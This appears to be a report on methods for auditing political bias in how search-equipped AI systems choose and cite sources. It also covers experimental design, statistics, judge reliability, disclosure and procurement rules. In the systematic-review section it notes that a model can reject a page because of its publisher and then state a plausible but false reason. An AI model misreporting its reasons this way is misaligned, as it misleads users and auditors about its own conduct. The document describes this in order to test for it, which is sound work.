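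The live web offers no such control. Rasheed and colleagues point out that rerunning the same steps may not reproduce a result, because the model can make different choices and a log does not record why. The auditor should therefore run each question several times and log failed runs too. If a model refuses more often when a question implies one side's answer, leaving out the refusals could create or hide a skew.

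### Hiding, swapping and removing sources

An auditor can use logs to find the stage where a skew appears, but needs an experiment to find the cause. The auditor saves the search results for each question and gives them back to the model, changing one thing at a time. They can hide or swap the publishers' names, remove a page, or alter the evidence on a page.

To hide a publisher's name, the auditor has to remove it from the title, the web address and the text. Even then, the model may identify the publisher by recognising a famous article's wording.

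In each condition, the auditor records which pages the model cites and scores how much of the answer each one supports. Changing the publisher's name on an article might leave the citations the same but alter how many sentences the model bases on that article.

### Counting the runs

Suppose the auditor has 100 questions and 10 saved results for each. To cancel out the effects of position, the auditor rotates each list as Song and colleagues did, so that every result appears once in every position. That takes 10 runs per question, or 1,000 runs for all 100. Doing this with the original names, with hidden names and with swapped names takes 3,000:

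100 questions × 10 rotations × 3 conditions = 3,000 runs

Trying every possible order of ten results would take 3,628,800 runs per question.

Rotation keeps nearly every result next to the same neighbours, so an average article that almost always follows an excellent one may look worse than it is. A Williams design, which statisticians use when one treatment may affect the next, solves this with a different set of ten orders, in which each result appears once in every position and once immediately after every other result. The number of runs stays the same.

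The 3,000 runs cover one wording of each question, one model and one date. Asking each question from both sides doubles the total to 6,000, and repeating the audit every three months brings it to 24,000 a year. If the model gives different answers to identical prompts, the auditor may need to run each prompt several times. Song and colleagues reduced this variation by fixing the settings that control randomness, but public chatbots usually don't offer those settings.

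### Why to resample questions

Runs on the same question are not independent, because they all draw on the same ten results. If the model cites three pages per run, each condition produces 3,000 citations, 30 for each question. If the results for a question happen to include an unusually good article from one side, most of the ten runs will probably cite it.

A standard formula shows how much this matters:

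Effective number of citations = citations ÷ [1 + (citations per question − 1) × correlation within a question]

With a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 citations provide about as much information as 441 independent ones. If 60% of them favour one side, the margin of error is about 4.6 points, whereas treating every citation as independent would give 1.8. A skew of 3 points would exceed the smaller margin but could easily be chance.

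Extra runs on the same 100 questions hardly help, because with this correlation they can never provide more information than 500 independent citations. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over 200 questions, with five orders each, would provide as much information as about 789 independent citations and cut the margin of error to 3.4 points. Each result would then appear in only half the positions, so the auditor would have to balance positions across questions.

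A bootstrap can give a confidence interval for the skew without the auditor knowing the correlation in advance. A computer draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, so some questions usually appear more than once and others are left out. It keeps all the runs for each question together and recalculates the skew. After a few thousand repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Resampling individual citations would separate those from the same question and make the interval too narrow.

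The auditor should pair each question's runs using the original names with its runs using swapped names, so that any peculiarity of the question affects both and largely cancels out. The auditor should also group different wordings of the same topic. OpenAI's 500 questions, for example, form 100 groups of five.

Song and colleagues resampled whole user requests in this way and refitted their model of source preference each time. They also corrected for the number of sites they tested. Without that correction, an auditor who tests 100 publishers at the usual 5% threshold should expect about five false alarms even if the AI model has no preferences.

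### Repeating the audit

An audit can go out of date as soon as the developer updates the model. Using both saved and live searches in each round helps explain any change. If a new version treats the saved results differently, the cause must be the model, because the documents are the same. If it treats the saved results as before but its live citations change, the cause is more likely to be the search engine, the queries or the web itself. The auditor should record the model version and date of every run, and finish each round quickly to avoid an update partway through.

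### What each kind of access can identify

Few auditors can carry out every step. Users of a public product usually see only its answers. Someone with an open model can examine its internal calculations but may not have access to a commercial search engine.

| Access | Biases it can identify | Biases it cannot identify |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | One-sided text; claims stronger than the cited pages; uneven coverage of cited pages; a skew in cited outlets against a stated baseline | Whether a skew arose in searching, opening or citing; whether a publisher's name caused it; whether the cited pages shaped the answer |
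| Answers with search logs | Slanted queries; a tendency to leave one side's results unopened or uncited | Why the model passed over a page; how much each page influenced the answer |
| Control over the documents | Effects of publishers' names, order and repetition; failure to respond to changed evidence | Skews in the live search engine; where in training a preference arose |
| Model weights | How much each document changed the probability of a statement; parts of the model that affect whether it cites | Skews in the search index and ranking; which training texts caused a preference, unless the training data is open |

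An independent evidence pool makes the first two kinds of access more useful because the auditor can then calculate selection ratios. Whatever access the auditor has, they still have to choose a standard of neutrality and defend it.

### Threats to validity

An AI judge may share the biases of the model it assesses. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used GPT-5 by default to process and judge answers from nine systems, including GPT-5 Deep Research, which had the best citation accuracy of the five research agents. That result may well be accurate, but a judge from the same family might accept a claim because both models learned the same information, even when the cited page doesn't contain the claim.

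A judge can also create a false skew if it mislabels one side more often than the other. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of the statements that favour a policy but only 80% of those that oppose it, and assigns the rest to the wrong side. Balanced answers would then appear to be 55% favourable. Comparing the results with original and swapped names reduces the problem, because the same errors affect both. But the errors also shrink the measured effect, so a real change of 10 points would appear as 7.

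*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* used a second judge, from a different model family than the tested model, to settle disputed grades. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a similar check, in which GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts that Claude had graded. The two judges differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite but didn't engage with the request. Judges from different families can still share biases from similar training data, so people with different political views should check a random sample, including cases where the AI judges agree.

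An auditor can't check citations to pages that are missing or behind a paywall. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not read about 15% of the cited addresses for these reasons, so they left them out of the relevant calculations. They reasoned that users probably could not read them either, but a search company may have a licence to use pages that the auditor can't open. The unreadable pages are also unlikely to be a random sample, since many newspapers and journals charge for access. The safest approach is to report a range. If 60 of 85 readable citations support their statements and another 15 are unreadable, the true rate for all 100 is between 60% and 75%.

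The programming interface that developers use may behave differently from the public product. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected answers with automated browser scripts because the programming interfaces didn't supply everything they needed. Anthropic adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on its website, Claude.ai, according to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). An audit through the programming interface could miss the effect of these instructions. Auditors can run a subset of their questions through both and check whether citations differ more between the two than between repeated runs on the same one.

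### What systematic reviews disclose

Long before AI search, readers of medical reviews had a similar problem. They couldn't tell which studies the reviewers had missed or rejected. Most journals now expect systematic reviews to follow PRISMA, a reporting guideline whose 2020 version has 27 items. Many reviewers also use GRADE to rate how certain a body of evidence is.

GRADE rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for flawed studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. Each rating applies to the evidence on one outcome, so a treatment might have high-certainty evidence that it relieves pain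 and low-certainty evidence that it is safe.

An AI system could disclose much of the same information:

| What a systematic review reports | What an AI system could disclose |
|---|---|
| Protocol and criteria for including studies | The agent's research plan and criteria, saved before it searches |
| Databases, full search terms, filters and dates | Search tool, exact queries, blocked sites and times |
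| Number of records found, screened and included | Number of pages returned, opened and cited |
| Studies that seemed eligible but were excluded, with reasons | Relevant pages that the agent opened but did not cite, with reasons |
| Risk of bias in each study and certainty of the evidence | A quality rating for each source and a certainty rating for each conclusion |

The system could easily publish its queries and page counts, because it needs them to run the search. The model's reasons and ratings are less trustworthy. It can reject a page because of the publisher and then give the study's sample size as a plausible reason, just as it can attach a suitable citation to a statement it has already written. An auditor could test that reason by changing the sample size and checking whether the decision changes.

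Search ranking is the hardest part to reproduce. Another researcher can enter a review's search terms into PubMed and get nearly the same records. Entering an agent's queries into a commercial search engine may produce different results, because the company often changes its ranking method, which it keeps private. Even with a log of the pages below the cut-off, an auditor could not tell why the engine ranked pages as it did.

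A systematic review can follow the PRISMA reporting guideline perfectly and still rest on a narrow search. Because the review reports its search, other experts can see that it was narrow and name the studies it missed. They could criticize an AI answer in the same way if it disclosed its queries and exclusions.

### What developers disclose and test

Developers currently publish general descriptions of how their search tools work, and their APIs return partial records, such as OpenAI's list of the URLs a model consulted. Their published tests of political bias focus on the text of answers.

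OpenAI excluded web search behaviour from its evaluation because that behaviour "involves separate systems for retrieval and source selection". The evaluation penalises answers that emphasise one legitimate perspective and omit others, but it does not test whether sources caused the omission. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models tested, was also the grader.

OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is a poor measure of how often answers to contested political questions are biased, because most conversations aren't about politics. If one response in 1,000 concerned such a question, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the responses to those questions.

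Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.7 at 95% and Sonnet 4.6 at 96% for even-handedness on prompts from across the political spectrum. In a separate test, it asked the models more than 200 questions about the US midterm elections, each worded three ways, and found that Opus searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 95%. Anthropic does not report which sites the models chose, and a model that always searched but cited only one party's favourite outlets would score 100% on the search test. It has published its method and data for the even-handedness test, so outsiders could repeat that test with web search switched on and record the sources.

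### What US and EU rules require

US federal guidance on biased AI applies to products that agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), implements President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". It requires contracts for large language models to address two principles. "Truth-seeking" means prioritising accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating responses in favour of ideological dogmas.

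The OMB memo requires agencies to request at least four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. None of these would necessarily reveal how a system chooses sources. An agency that decides it needs more can ask for the methods and results of bias tests, or for features that make a model cite its sources. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

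Individual agencies have since issued their own instructions. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) sent a letter on the two principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that Pentagon acquisition leaders received a memo about the principles in October.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, came closest to requiring a search log. An early draft of its contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required systems to summarise their intermediate steps and provide "complete source attribution", with links to the materials used in a response and excerpts from them. This requirement would not have covered pages the system found and rejected. According to the law firm Venable (2026), a revised draft prohibited contractors from intentionally embedding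 partisan judgements through several methods, including the references a model retrieves.

GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that it covers chatbots, agents and similar products that the government buys. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause no longer bans embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Will doesn't mention the source attribution requirement, so the final clause may not include it.

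The final clause allows the government to run its own automated tests for bias and requires contractors to report, within seven days, changes that materially increase bias. Federal auditors could therefore use much of the design described here on systems the government buys. The clause gives outside researchers no right to run such tests, and the early draft did not require the government to share its test data or methods.

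Outside researchers may be able to get internal data through Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission designates these services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Detailed rules for the requests took effect in October 2025. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and show that they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections or public debate. A national regulator decides whether to approve the request, and the company can ask for changes if it lacks the data or if disclosure would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

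Google Search is a designated service, so a researcher could plausibly request the queries and candidate pages behind its AI Overviews. For a separate chatbot or research agent, the right to request this data depends on whether the Commission has designated that product or a service that includes it. The EU's AI Act applies more widely. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but that summary does not cover the pages a model retrieves when it answers a question.
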